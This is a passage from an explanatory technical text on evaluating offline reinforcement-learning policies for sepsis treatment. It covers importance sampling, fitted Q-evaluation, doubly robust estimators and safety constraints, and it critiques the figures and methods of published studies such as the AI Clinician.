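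### Penalising distance from past cases

*From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (Wanjari, 2026) proposes *geometric pessimism*, a safeguard that needs less computation. It treats each recorded state and action as a point and measures the average distance to its ten nearest neighbours. The 30 percent of points with the smallest average distances keep their full reward, and the rest lose more reward as the distance grows. The method calculates these penalties once, then runs ordinary IQL with the reduced rewards.

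On data from a simulated hopping robot, the average score rose from 80 to 99, and its spread across five training runs fell by about three quarters. On two other robots, the changes were well within the variation between runs.

The sepsis results are much weaker evidence. Wanjari reports that the new policy improves on the doctors' decisions by 0.0138, while ordinary IQL does worse than the doctors by 0.0169. But these figures compare the Q-values the learner gave its own actions with those it gave the doctors' actions, so a learner that overestimates its preferred actions would also score well. Wanjari doesn't estimate survival. Agreement with doctors near the end of the stay rose from 75 to 86 percent, but that includes patients who died, and agreement doesn't show that the choice was right.

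The method also does less than its theory suggests. Wanjari proves that subtracting a large enough penalty for distance gives a safe underestimate for unfamiliar actions, provided that true and estimated values both change smoothly and that the estimates are accurate on the recorded data. The estimates are wrong for the four lucky patients, so the proof does not cover them. In training, the penalties apply only to recorded actions, so they make isolated cases less attractive, but the method never tests an action that nobody took. The smoothness assumption is also doubtful in medicine, where a slightly higher dose can be toxic.

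Methods based on distance or density also can't distinguish an unusual treatment from an unusual patient. The record of a patient with a rare combination of organ failures is far from the others whatever treatment the doctor chose. Developers should check whether the penalties fall mainly on the sickest patients, because the policy may have little reliable basis for choosing between treatments for them.

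### Errors that pessimism leaves in place

Pessimism corrects for having too few cases, so it can't remove confounding. In the severity example, 500 patients got the useful drug and 500 did not, so the learner subtracts the same 0.045 from both survival rates and still withholds the drug.

Pessimism can also lead a learner to keep recommending a worse treatment because it is common. Suppose doctors gave one treatment to 900 patients, of whom 70 percent survived, and an alternative to nine patients, of whom eight survived. After subtracting a penalty for uncertainty, the learner values the common treatment at 0.67 and the alternative at 0.56, so it recommends the common one. If the alternative's true survival rate is close to 90 percent, this choice leads to about 20 more deaths per 100 patients. It would be more cautious to study the alternative, but an offline learner can't run a trial.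 Builders can find these cases by training with several strengths of pessimism and listing the states where the recommendation changes. Clinicians can then judge whether to test the rarer action in a trial.

Sometimes the reward leaves out a harm. If a common dose damages the kidneys but the reward counts only survival to discharge, the learner has 900 cases in which the dose looks fine. Having many cases makes the estimate of survival more reliable but gives no information about outcomes the reward leaves out. Hard safety rules can block such a dose, but only if someone already knows it is harmful.

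Pessimism changes the choice only when some actions have been tried more often than others. If doctors had tried all five drugs on four patients each, the learner would subtract 0.50 from every value and the ranking would stay the same. In 93 percent of such datasets, at least one drug would have worked for all four patients, and the learner would recommend it. The only warning would be the drug's low value of 0.50 after the subtraction, which a doctor shown only the drug's name would not see. A system should therefore show how many similar patients received the recommended treatment, and give no recommendation when every option has too few.

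## Estimating a policy's value before anyone uses it

A hospital deciding whether to adopt a policy wants to know how many of its patients would survive under it. The records show how many survived under the doctors' own decisions, which was 66 percent of the 200 patients on the invented ward from the first section. If nobody has followed the policy, analysts must estimate its survival rate from the records of patients whose doctors followed their own judgement. This is called *off-policy evaluation*.

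The backward calculation gives an estimate of 78 percent for the recommended policy, but the estimate from the 30 patients on the ward whose care happened to match the policy is 70 percent.

### Reweighting past patients

*Importance sampling* gives a past patient more weight if the new policy was likelier than the doctors to make the same choices. After *t* decisions, patient *i* has the weight:

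$$\rho_{i,1:t}=\prod_{k=1}^{t}\frac{p_{i,k}}{d_{i,k}}$$

Here *p* is the probability that the new policy, π, would make the choice that the patient's doctor made at decision *k*, and *d* is the probability of that choice under the behaviour policy. If the new policy prescribes a single action in each state, the numerator is 1 when the doctor chose that action and 0 otherwise. A patient is therefore removed from the calculation if the doctor departed from the policy even once.

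On the ward, doctors gave the morning drug to half of the 200 patients. Sixty of those patients stabilised, and doctors withheld the evening dose from ten of them, as the policy advises. The chance of that care was 0.5 × 1/6, so each of the ten has a weight of 12. Of the 40 who stayed unstable, 20 got the drug again, so each of those has a weight of 4. Nine of the ten and 12 of the 20 survived, so the policy's estimated survival rate is (12 × 9 + 4 × 12)/200 = 0.78, or 78 percent. The unweighted figure of 70 percent was too low because stable patients made up only a third of those whose care matched the policy, while 60 percent of patients stabilise after the morning drug.

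The three common versions are ordinary, weighted and per-decision importance sampling:

$$\hat v_{\text{IS}}=\frac1n\sum_i \rho_i G_i \qquad \hat v_{\text{WIS}}=\frac{\sum_i \rho_i G_i}{\sum_i \rho_i} \qquad \hat v_{\text{PDIS}}=\frac1n\sum_i\sum_t \gamma^{t-1}\rho_{i,1:t}\,r_{i,t}$$

*G* is a patient's total discounted reward, ρ with no step number is the weight over the whole stay, and *n* is the number of patients.

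The ordinary version is unbiased if the behaviour probabilities are right and doctors sometimes chose each action the policy would take, but it has high variance. If slightly more patients match than expected and nearly all of them survive, it can estimate survival at over 100 percent. The weighted version divides by the total weight, which keeps the estimate within the range of observed outcomes. This introduces a bias that shrinks as cases accumulate but can be serious when there are few. With only one matching patient, for example, the estimate is that patient's outcome.

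The per-decision version weights each reward only by the decisions made up to that point, because a drug given on Wednesday can't affect a reward earned on Monday. This reduces variance when rewards arrive throughout the stay. When the only reward is survival at the end, it gives the same result as the ordinary version.

In a hospital, nobody knows the behaviour probabilities, so analysts have to model them. Suppose the ward's analyst modelled the evening choice from the patient's evening condition alone, overlooking doctors' tendency to continue a drug they had already started. The weights would become 5 and 2.9 instead of 12 and 4. Ordinary importance sampling would then estimate survival at 40 percent, and the weighted version would estimate it at 74 percent. The analyst can check the weights by averaging them over all patients. The average should be about 1, but here it is 0.54, which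 shows that something is wrong.

### How 18 decisions use up the data

If a fixed policy agrees with the doctors 80 percent of the time at each of 18 steps, independently, the chance that it matches a patient's whole stay is 0.8¹⁸, or 1.8 percent. In a dataset of 20,000 patients, about 360 would match throughout. At 50 percent agreement, the expected number falls to 0.08, and 93 percent of such datasets would contain no matches. A dataset would need 262,144 patients for the expected number of matches to reach one.

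Agreement at one step isn't independent of agreement at the others. A policy and the doctors may agree for days about a patient who needs little treatment, then disagree repeatedly about a difficult one. This produces more complete matches than this calculation predicts, but the extra matches come mostly from easy cases, which provide little evidence about the policy's unusual advice.

The *effective sample size* measures how much information remains after weighting:

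$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Here *w* is each patient's weight. The effective sample size equals the number of matching patients if their weights are all equal, and is close to 1 if one weight is much larger than the rest. On the ward it is 200²/(10 × 12² + 20 × 4²), or about 23. An estimate of 78 percent from 23 patients has a margin of error of roughly 17 points, a range that includes the doctors' 66 percent. The ward's records therefore can't establish that the recommended policy is better than what the doctors did.

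Rare treatments, like long stays, can make the effective sample small. Rhee's study of the Korean stroke registry covered 44,894 patients and only two decisions, but the effective sample size was 93.6. Some treatments were rare, and the largest weight was 9.8 × 10¹⁴. A weight that large implies treatment probabilities too small for any model fitted to 45,000 patients to estimate.

An estimate of a policy's value may be unreliable even when the policy closely agrees with past decisions. *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation* (2023) used a sepsis simulator in which the recorded decisions followed the best policy, except that each step had a 10 percent chance of a random choice. With 1,000 simulated patients, per-decision importance sampling had an average effective sample size of 77. Its ranking of several policies had a correlation of only about 0.60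 with their true ranking, where 1 is a perfect match.

Readers can misread published tables if they ignore the effective sample size. In *Smart Imitator*, Perera, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared their method for learning from imperfect clinicians with several earlier methods on sepsis records from MIMIC-IV. The score below comes from a weighted per-decision estimator, and higher is better.

| Policy | Effective sample size | Score | Estimated mortality |
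|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 37,915 | 9.40 | 21.4% |
| Neural fitted Q iteration | 80 | 12.80 | 16.0% |
| D3QN, a deep Q-network | 1,266 | 3.47 | 14.8% |
| Smart Imitator, best version | 860 | 20.40 | 11.9% |

Neural fitted Q iteration appears to beat the clinicians, but its score is based on an effective sample of 80 decision steps. The test set had roughly 3,100 patients with about 12 steps each, so 80 steps are equivalent to fewer than seven complete stays. Smart Imitator's effective sample of 860 steps is equivalent to about 70 stays.

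The last two columns also conflict. D3QN scores far below the clinicians, yet its estimated mortality is much lower than theirs. Perera and colleagues estimated mortality by grouping past patients by expected return and calculating the share of each group that died. But patients can have high expected returns because they were less ill, so these estimates don't show that a policy with a higher expected return would prevent deaths.

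### Fitting a value for the finished policy

*Fitted Q-evaluation*, or FQE, uses regression instead of weights. It works like fitted Q iteration, but the policy is already fixed, so it uses the value of the policy's own next action instead of the highest value available:

$$\hat Q_{k+1}=\arg\min_f \sum_{(s,a,r,s')}\Big(r+\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\,\hat Q_k(s',a')-f(s,a)\Big)^2$$

The policy's estimated value is the average of these Q-values over the patients' first states, using the actions the policy would choose. FQE doesn't need the behaviour probabilities. It also learns from patients whose care differed from the policy, since a patient who got a different drug in the morning still provides evidence about the evening. On the ward, all 200 patients contribute to the evening values, whereas importance sampling uses only 30.

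FQE therefore varies less, but it can be badly biased if the state omits relevant information or the regression isn't flexible enough to represent the true values. If doctors never took the action that the policy recommends, importance sampling has no matching patients, so the problem is obvious. FQE extrapolates from other patients and produces a number that looks ordinary. Switching to FQE because the effective sample size is too small doesn't supply the missing evidence.

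FQE fits a second set of Q-values because the learning algorithm's own values are biased upward. The algorithm chose its policy because those values were high, including the ones that were high by luck. In the earlier example with four rarely used drugs, fixing the chosen drug and evaluating it on new patients would bring its average recorded survival down from 97 percent to the true 80 percent. Removing this bias requires both a fixed policy and new patients, because if FQE reuses the training patients, the same lucky survivors will raise its estimate.

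In about 450 training runs on the stroke registry, Rhee found that the learners' own Q-values gave estimates 5 to 131 times as large as the FQE estimates. The highest ratios may be partly due to small denominators, because the gains FQE estimated were close to zero. Even a factor of 5 would make a negligible benefit look worth publishing. Rhee recommends against interpreting the learner's own values alone when they are at least twice the FQE estimate, but there is no good reason to use them to evaluate a policy even when the two agree.

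### Correcting the fitted value with real outcomes

*Doubly robust* estimation starts with fitted values and corrects them using the outcomes of patients who received the policy's treatment. Working backwards from the last decision, it computes:

$$\hat V^{\text{DR}}_t=\hat V(s_t)+\rho_t\left(r_t+\gamma\hat V^{\text{DR}}_{t+1}-\hat Q(s_t,a_t)\right)$$

Here ρ_t is the ratio for one decision, not the product of the ratios for all decisions. The term in brackets is the error in the fitted value for that patient.

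For example, the policy withholds the drug from stable patients in the evening, and 90 percent of those patients survive. Suppose the regression wrongly predicts 80 percent. Doctors withheld the drug from 40 of the 100 stable patients, so each of the 40 has a weight of 2.5. The predictions for these 40 are too low by 0.10 on average, so the correction is 40 × 2.5 × 0.10/100 = 0.10, which raises the estimate to 90 percent. If the regression had been right, the average correction would have been zero even with the wrong weights. The method is called doubly robust because it needs only one of the two models to be correct.

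If both are wrong, the errors can combine. Suppose the analyst also thinks doctors withheld the drug from 80 percent of stable patients. The weight falls to 1.25, the correction is only 0.05, and the estimate reaches only 85 percent. In a long stay, the corrections also multiply the ratios from successive decisions, so the estimate again has the high variance of importance sampling. Rhee tried a weighted doubly robust estimator with the weights capped at 10. Its estimate of the gain differed from the FQE estimate by 0.055, about eight times the 0.0069 gain being studied.

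| Estimator | What it needs | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary importance sampling | Correct behaviour probabilities, and many patients whose care matches the policy | Variance |
| Weighted importance sampling | The same | Variance, plus bias when few patients match |
| Per-decision importance sampling | The same, and rewards throughout the stay if it is to help | Variance, usually less than the ordinary version |
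| Fitted Q-evaluation | A sufficient state, a suitable regression and good coverage | Bias |
| Doubly robust | Correct behaviour probabilities or correct fitted values | Variance, plus bias when both models are wrong |

All of these estimators assume that no unrecorded factor influenced both treatment and outcome.

### Choosing between policies

*Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Tang and Wiens, 2021) provides much of the evidence for using FQE in medicine. Tang and Wiens trained 96 policies in a sepsis simulator, where they could calculate each policy's true value, and checked how well each estimator ranked them. FQE had the highest correlation with the true ranking (0.89), followed by weighted importance sampling (0.74), simulation with a model learned from the data (0.66) and a weighted doubly robust estimator (0.64). Ranking by the learner's own Q-values gave a correlation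 below 0.3.

FQE was also the slowest, because it needs a new series of regressions for each policy. Tang and Wiens therefore suggested using weighted importance sampling to make a shortlist and FQE to choose from it. Using FQE on a shortlist of 24 policies did slightly better than using it on all 96.

The main test was easier than evaluation on real hospital records would be. It used 10,000 simulated patients for training and another 10,000 for evaluation, all given treatments chosen uniformly at random. Every treatment was therefore common in the data, and no unrecorded factor could have influenced the choice. The results support FQE over the alternatives when coverage is good, but they can't show how accurate FQE is on records where doctors almost always avoided the treatment being evaluated.

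Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, called for a critical reexamination of this research after testing evaluation methods on real sepsis records from MIMIC-III. They compared ten policies using nine measures, three reward designs, 13 patient groups and five random seeds, for a total of 17,550 evaluations. Five of the policies were deliberately naive, including one that chose doses at random, one that gave no drugs and one that gave every patient the highest dose of both drugs.

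The table gives some of their results on the whole test set, with a reward based on an early-warning score for deterioration. Scores closer to zero are better. The bootstrapped column gives results from repeating weighted importance sampling on resampled patients.

| Policy | Weighted importance sampling | Bootstrapped | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random doses | −3.84 | −4.40 | −0.35 |
| Naive policy called "weight" | −3.78 | −4.73 | −0.30 |
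| Highest doses for everyone | −4.62 | −4.81 | −0.19 |
| No drugs | −4.58 | −5.76 | −1.55 |
| Deep Q-network | −3.79 | −3.88 | −0.14 |
| Conservative Q-learning | −4.10 | −4.48 | −0.71 |

The doctors' actual score was −4.39. Weighted importance sampling therefore scores random doses above the doctors' decisions, and gives the best score to "weight", a policy that almost never chose the same dose as the doctors. Doubly robust estimation scores all ten policies far above the doctors, and gives the second-best score to giving every patient the highest doses. Nobody would treat patients based on these numbers, so there is no reason to trust the same estimators when they give the deep Q-network a good score.

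Weighted importance sampling also gave the same score, −4.58, to the no-drug policy, a policy of alternating doses and batch-constrained Q-learning, most likely because the same few patients dominated all three estimates. Luo and colleagues found that their model of the doctors' behaviour tended to be least accurate for actions with small estimated probabilities, which produce the largest weights. Recalibrating the model made the large weights even larger.

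When the reward was survival alone, the learned policies generally scored higher than the naive ones. But the rankings changed with the reward and the estimator, so they are poor evidence for choosing any of these policies.

A no-treatment policy can get a high estimated value for two reasons. One is the confounding by indication described earlier, which *Trajectory Inspection* (2020) warns about when severity is missing from the state. The other, described in *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021), remains even when severity is recorded. Doctors almost always treat critical patients, so when a policy of never treating them is evaluated, the patients who died get weights near zero and their deaths barely affect the estimate.

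In the earlier hospital example, with 500 severe and 500 mild patients, a policy of treating nobody has a true mortality of 30 percent. If doctors had treated every severe patient, the only untreated patients would be mild, and weighted importance sampling would estimate the policy's mortality at 10 percent. The average weight would be 0.5 instead of 1, which would again be a sign of the problem.

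### Comparing patients by how closely their care matched

*Concordance analysis* compares the outcomes of past patients whose treatment was close to the policy's advice with the outcomes of other patients. It is popular because its results are easy to understand. According to *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019), patients in the AI Clinician study had the lowest mortality when their treatment was similar to the policy's recommendation. Perera and colleagues plotted mortality against the difference between the recommended and actual doses, and expected a good policy to produce a V shape, with the lowest mortality where the difference was zero.

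A harmful policy can pass this test. In the original version of the hospital example, doctors gave a useful drug mainly to severe patients. Mortality was 18 percent among patients whose care matched a policy of never giving the drug and 33 percent among the rest, so concordance analysis would strongly favour that policy, although following it would raise the hospital's mortality. The same problem can arise with doses. Sicker patients usually get more vasopressor, so a policy of giving none will show mortality rising steadily with the difference between advice and treatment, which looks like half of the V.

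Perera and colleagues plotted patients with low, medium and high organ-failure scores separately. This helps, but patients with the same score can still differ in ways that influenced their doctors' decisions.

Length of stay creates another bias when the analysis requires complete agreement. With 80 percent agreement per step, a patient with three decisions has a 51 percent chance of matching throughout, compared with 1.8 percent for a patient with 18. The matching group therefore consists mostly of short stays, which end in quick recovery or early death. The policy will look excellent or terrible depending on which of these is more common, regardless of its advice.

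In a randomised trial, chance decides who is treated according to the policy, so the two groups are alike on average before treatment starts. In concordance analysis, the groups depend on doctors' treatment decisions, so they may already differ. The method can still help clinicians find patients whose treatment differed greatly from the policy's advice and review their charts.

### What a narrow interval leaves out

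A 95 percent confidence interval normally shows how much an estimate would vary across different samples of patients from the same source. Every sample would have the same confounding, exclusions and errors in the table, so the interval doesn't reflect them. For example, it would not show that binning had inflated the FQE estimates for the insulin records described earlier.

In *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for steroid doses on data from 3,070 intensive-care patients. They used FQE to estimate its value at 1.94 (interval 1.91 to 1.96), compared with 1.84 (1.82 to 1.87) for the doctors. The policy had a similar advantage in 372 patients from another database.

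The values are hard to reconcile with the reward. The reward was +1 if a patient survived and −1 if the patient died, and 38.6 percent died, so the doctors' average from survival alone should be about 0.23. The study also describes small daily bonuses for improving organ function and blood sugar, worth at most 0.15 a day for up to seven days. Even with the maximum bonus for every patient every day, the average would be below 1.3. Unless the study rescaled the rewards without saying so or calculated the average in some other way, 1.84 is impossible, and a reader could not tell this from the narrow interval.

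The choice of patients is another problem. Zhang and colleagues excluded anyone with no record of receiving steroids, so every steroid-free day in the data comes from a patient who got steroids at some other time. Yet the policy differs from the doctors mainly by withholding steroids more often. The second database can't correct this because Zhang and colleagues appear to have applied the same criteria to it. Doctors there may also have given steroids to sicker patients, which would confound both databases in the same way. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that confounding may remain and say the policy should only be used to generate hypotheses.

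Different estimators can also give conflicting values for the same policy, and an estimate that varies little between runs can still depend heavily on its assumptions. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) evaluated one policy in a sepsis simulator. An estimator based on Q-values gave 0.546, varying by only about 0.003 between runs, while one based on weights gave 0.386, varying by about 0.087. When the researchers allowed conditions to differ from those in the data, the Q-value estimate fell to 0.381 at the largest difference they tried.

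### Reporting an estimate

The following procedure makes an estimate much harder to misread, though it can't turn historical records into a trial.

1. Fix the policy, the definition of the states and the analysis before opening the test data, and record the date. If anyone changes the policy after seeing the result, the test data have become training data and the next version needs new ones.
2. Test on a later period and, where possible, on other hospitals. In the stroke registry, a policy trained on patients from before 2018 chose the same treatment as the doctors for only 65.4 percent of later patients, after a change in guidelines. OVISS, the vasopressin study, evaluated its rule on records from several hospitals.
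3. Report weighted importance sampling, FQE and a doubly robust estimate, including any that are unfavourable. If they disagree about whether the policy beats the doctors, then the records haven't answered the question.
4. Give the effective sample size in patients, the average weight, and the number of deaths among the patients who carry most of the weight. Rhee treats an effective sample below 10 percent of the patients as too small, but a percentage isn't enough by itself, since 10 percent of 300 patients is only 30.
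5. Evaluate random treatment, no treatment, maximum treatment and a clone of the doctors in the same way. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* includes a random policy for this purpose. If an absurd policy beats the doctors, the estimator isn't fit to judge the others.
6. State which uncertainties the interval covers, and repeat the analysis with the alternative time steps, rewards and confounding assumptions chosen in advance.

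*Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) follows much of this procedure. Loop diuretics remove excess fluid, and doctors vary in when they start and stop them. The study used data from 36,570 stays at a Michigan hospital by patients who needed oxygen soon after admission. Each day, the policy could recommend giving or withholding a diuretic.

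Their pipeline, PROP-RL, first splits the development data, from 2015 to 2018, into training and validation sets in ten ways. It then tries many ways of grouping patients into states, estimates how often doctors gave the drug in each state, and chooses the settings that do best across all ten splits. Finally, it trains one policy on all the development data and tests it on the 6,805 stays from 2019.

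The policy deferred to doctors in 36 of the 60 states, where the choice seemed to make little difference. It recommended what most doctors already did in 22 others and contradicted the majority in only two. As a result, the effective sample size was 3,168, nearly half the number of test stays. When Lee and colleagues removed the deferral rule, no policy reached the 10 percent effective sample size they required. When they kept the rule but used only one division of the data and one way of grouping patients, the worst policy had an estimated mortality of 7.5 percent, higher than the doctors' 6.2 percent.

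Weighted importance sampling estimated that the final policy would reduce mortality from 6.2 to 5.7 percent. The reported *P* value of 0.03 comes from a one-sided test, and the 95 percent interval for the reduction, −0.03 to 1.05 percentage points, just includes zero. Lee and colleagues report similar improvements with a learned model, FQE and a doubly robust estimator.

Among the 2,152 stays that passed through either of the two states where the policy disagreed with most doctors, estimated mortality fell from 3.8 to 2.2 percent (interval for the reduction, 0.4 to 2.8 points). This is the study's most striking result, but it is weaker than it looks because the effective sample size was 550, at which 2.2 percent mortality corresponds to about 12 deaths. Patients could also enter those states several days into the stay, after earlier treatment had influenced whether they got there.

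Confounding could explain the difference too. Patients in those two states were older than average and had mildly impaired kidneys, and doctors gave diuretics to only about a third of them. If doctors chose the patients who looked strong enough to tolerate the drug, those patients would have been more likely to survive anyway. The study's estimate of mortality under the doctors' usual behaviour matched the actual figure, but this doesn't rule out confounding. The effective sample size listed for that estimate equals the number of stays, which happens only when all the weights are equal, and equal weights always reproduce the actual mortality.

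Lee and colleagues used data from one hospital and did not write a formal protocol or register the study, so outsiders can't rule out that someone consulted the 2019 results while developing the policy. They regard the result only as a reason to consider a prospective study.

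## Searching a policy for dangerous recommendations

A policy can make lethal recommendations for some patients even when an accurate estimate shows that it improves survival on average. Suppose a policy raises survival by 3 percentage points in 95 percent of patients and lowers it by 40 points in the other 5 percent. Among 10,000 patients, it prevents 285 deaths in 9,500 of them and causes 200 deaths in the other 500, so average survival rises by 0.85 points. If a hospital identified those 500 patients and did not apply the policy to them, average survival would rise by 2.85 points instead.

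Outcome estimates are unlikely to reveal those patients. An effective sample of 100 contains about five of them, and two extra deaths among five people would be hard to distinguish from chance. Someone therefore has to check the recommendations themselves against medical knowledge.

### Four hazards in the AI Clinician

Safety engineers use hazard analysis to work back from a harm to the decisions that could cause it. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) applied this method to the AI Clinician. The four hazards were too little or too much fluid, and too little or too much vasopressor. Clinical experts helped turn each hazard into a scenario that a computer can find in the records. Central venous pressure, measured in the large veins near the heart, is a rough guide to how much fluid is in the circulation. Pressures below are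 in mm Hg.

| Hazard | Patient's condition | Unsafe decision | Times the condition occurred | Clinicians' unsafe decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated low blood pressure | Mean pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| Excessive blood pressure | Mean pressure above 95 | Vasopressor above 0.65 micrograms per kg per minute | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
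| Untreated lack of fluid | Mean pressure at most 55, central venous pressure at most 5 | No fluid | 661 | 356 (54%) |
| Fluid overload | Mean pressure at least 75, central venous pressure at least 15, over 10 litres accumulated | More than 240 mL of fluid an hour | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

Clinicians made one of these decisions at 21,489 of 984,269 decision points, or 2.2 percent. (The counts in the table add up to exactly 1,000 more, so either some decisions fit two scenarios or the paper contains a typo.) The AI Clinician recommended one at 20,079 points. In three scenarios, it recommended them less often than clinicians made them, but the difference for patients short of fluid was not statistically significant.

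The doctors may have had good reasons for these decisions. They left low blood pressure untreated mostly in patients with low organ-failure scores and low lactate, who may have been well enough to tolerate it. Some patients were probably dying and no longer receiving active treatment, although the researchers tried to exclude them. Others, such as patients with bleeding around the brain, may have needed an unusually high pressure. The scenarios are therefore more useful for finding bad advice than for comparing the system with doctors.

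Festor and colleagues then retrained the system, subtracting 30 points from the reward wherever a doctor in the training data had made an unsafe decision. Unsafe recommendations fell to 18,929. They emphasise that this is 12 percent below the clinicians' total, but it is only 6 percent below the original system's. The retrained system still gave advice that they call "obviously" dangerous at about one decision point in 52.

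The paper also concludes that making the policy safer reduced its performance only slightly, because its estimated value fell from 99.5 to 90, compared with 0 for the clinicians. If the rewards were still +100 for survival and -100 for death, as in the original system, these values imply that almost no patients die under the policy before retraining and about half die under the clinicians' care. Neither death rate is believable, so we can't use the values to tell how retraining affected survival.

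Later work has reused the definitions. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested whether 38 doctors in a simulated ward would catch unsafe advice based on the same kinds of extreme dosing. According to *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, doctors who tried out the cases beforehand agreed with 93 percent of the safe and unsafe labels. These doctors came from a critical care research group at Imperial College London, where the system's developers work, so doctors elsewhere might agree less often.

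The list of hazards is also short. It omits giving fluids to patients with heart failure, for instance, and each dose is checked separately. Jia, Burden and Lawton (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, had already criticised sepsis systems for choosing vasopressor doses from the patient's current state alone. Such a system could go from no vasopressor to a high dose in one step without matching any of the four scenarios.

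### Why a penalty is weaker than a prohibition

On that scale, survival is worth 200 points more than death, so a 30-point penalty offsets a 15-percentage-point increase in the chance of survival. The policy will still recommend an unsafe action if the estimated increase is larger. A few patients who survived by chance can easily inflate an estimate by that much, as in the earlier example of the rarely used drugs.

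Grouping patients weakens the penalty further. The original AI Clinician gave the same advice to everyone in each of its 750 patient groups. If the retrained version did the same, and only a fifth of the untreated patients in a group had dangerously low pressure, the average penalty for withholding treatment would be 6 points, or 3 percentage points of survival. The data also contain no penalty for unsafe actions that no doctor took. A penalty above 200 points would outweigh any real gain in survival from an action that was certain to be a violation, but grouping would still dilute the penalty, and errors in Q-values can exceed any possible gain.

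A *hard exclusion* removes unsafe actions before the system chooses:

$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)}Q(s,a)$$

Here 𝒜_safe(*s*) is the set of permitted actions, which should depend on the patient's own measurements rather than the group's average. An excluded action can't be selected, however inflated its Q-value is. The exclusion must also apply to the "max" in the Bellman equation during training. Otherwise, the estimated value of the current treatment can depend on a forbidden treatment being given at the next step.

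Exclusions cover only known hazards, and they treat pressures of 54 and 56 as completely different. Some patients need an exception, so doctors must be able to override the exclusions. Several exclusions together may also rule out every action. The system should then refer the decision to a doctor instead of choosing the least bad option.

### Limits on average cost

*Constrained reinforcement learning* gives each unsafe event a cost *c* and looks for the policy with the highest reward whose expected total cost stays within a limit κ:

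$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c_t\Big]\le\kappa$$

Many algorithms do this by raising a penalty until the average cost falls to the limit. Because the limit applies only to the average, it can allow rare but severe violations. If each violation has a cost of 1, γ is 1 and κ is 0.02, the limit allows one violation each in two of every 100 patients, even if both die. Zhao notes that when a rare violation is severe, a system may also need guardrails on individual actions and clinicians with the authority to intervene.

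Someone must also decide what counts as a cost. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which describes the MedGym simulators, counts up to three violated clinical criteria, chiefly high lactate. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) sets its lactate limit at 8.5 mmol/L and acknowledges that the figure needs more clinical scrutiny. The standard definition of septic shock includes lactate above 2 mmol/L, so a patient at 8 could be gravely ill without adding any cost.

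### Constraints inferred from doctors' behaviour

In *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare*, Fang, Liu and Gong (2024) found that an ordinary reinforcement learning policy recommended vasopressor doses above 0.75 micrograms per kg per minute in 7.4 percent of decisions, compared with 2.3 percent for doctors. It changed the dose by more than that amount between steps 21 percent of the time, compared with 2.5 percent for doctors. When they added a hand-written safety constraint, the policy avoided both problems by never giving the drug. They then tried to learn the constraint from doctors' behaviour.

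Fang and colleagues generate imaginary treatment histories by conditioning a model on unrealistically good results. They then train a neural network to assign a high cost to these histories and a low cost to doctors' real ones. A policy trained with the learned cost produced no high doses or sudden changes, but its highest dose was 0.11. The paper gives the typical range as 0.1 to 0.2, so a patient in deep shock would get far too little. This makes it hard to accept the paper's claim that the policy is not overly conservative.

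The reported results also conflict, unless they use different units or patients. The policy's root-mean-square difference from doctors' doses is 1.13, compared with 0.32 for a policy that never gives the drug. If all the policy's doses lie between 0 and 0.11, its difference can't exceed 0.32 + 0.11 = 0.43.

The larger problem is that the method treats whatever doctors did as safe. In intensive care, that includes deliberately stopping treatment for dying patients.

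### Toxic mimicry

Ren and Liao use the term *toxic mimicry* for when a model copies harmful patterns in past care, such as the withdrawal of treatment from patients moved to comfort care. The sepsis records don't mark these patients, so the withdrawal appears only as a lower dose following a higher lactate. A model that learns this pattern may recommend less support for a patient who could still recover.

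Ren and Liao, who presented their audit at the American Medical Informatics Association's symposium in November 2026, looked for this by altering a patient's recorded physiology and comparing the recommended doses. In the lactate test described earlier, which MedDT failed, they set lactate to each of 15 levels throughout the previous 24 hours of the record. The rank correlation between lactate and dose was −0.67 for MedDT and +1.00 for the comparison model.

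The paper's abstract describes the lactate result as a fall in vasopressor dose, but the test measured a combination of vasopressor and fluid, so a reduction in fluid alone could explain it. In another test, which measured vasopressors separately, Ren and Liao lowered blood pressure alone, then lowered it while raising heart rate and lactate, which should call for a steeper increase in the dose. MedDT responded almost identically both times. On newer records from the same hospital, it recommended less vasopressor when all three measurements worsened than when only blood pressure did, which is more direct evidence of dangerous advice than the lactate result.

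The remaining test added random noise to creatinine, a measure of kidney function. MedDT's doses changed about twice as much as the comparison model's. Ren and Liao count this as a fault, but kidney function can be a good reason to change fluid doses.

Altered records can also describe patients who could not exist. MedDT's inputs include earlier doses, which stayed the same when lactate was changed, so some records combined a dangerous lactate level with very little past treatment. A failed test is therefore a reason to investigate the model, but it does not prove that the model copied comfort care. Passing the test also does not show that a policy improves survival, as Ren and Liao acknowledge.

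Removing comfort-care patients from the training data can create a different bias. *Trajectory Inspection* describes the AI Clinician's exclusion rule, which removed patients who had received vasopressors, were off them by the end of the record, and died within the next 24 hours. The rule removes deaths that followed stopping vasopressors but keeps the survivors, so stopping looks safer than it was. Where charts contain explicit comfort-care orders, excluding patients based on those orders avoids selecting them by whether they died.

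### States from which few patients recover

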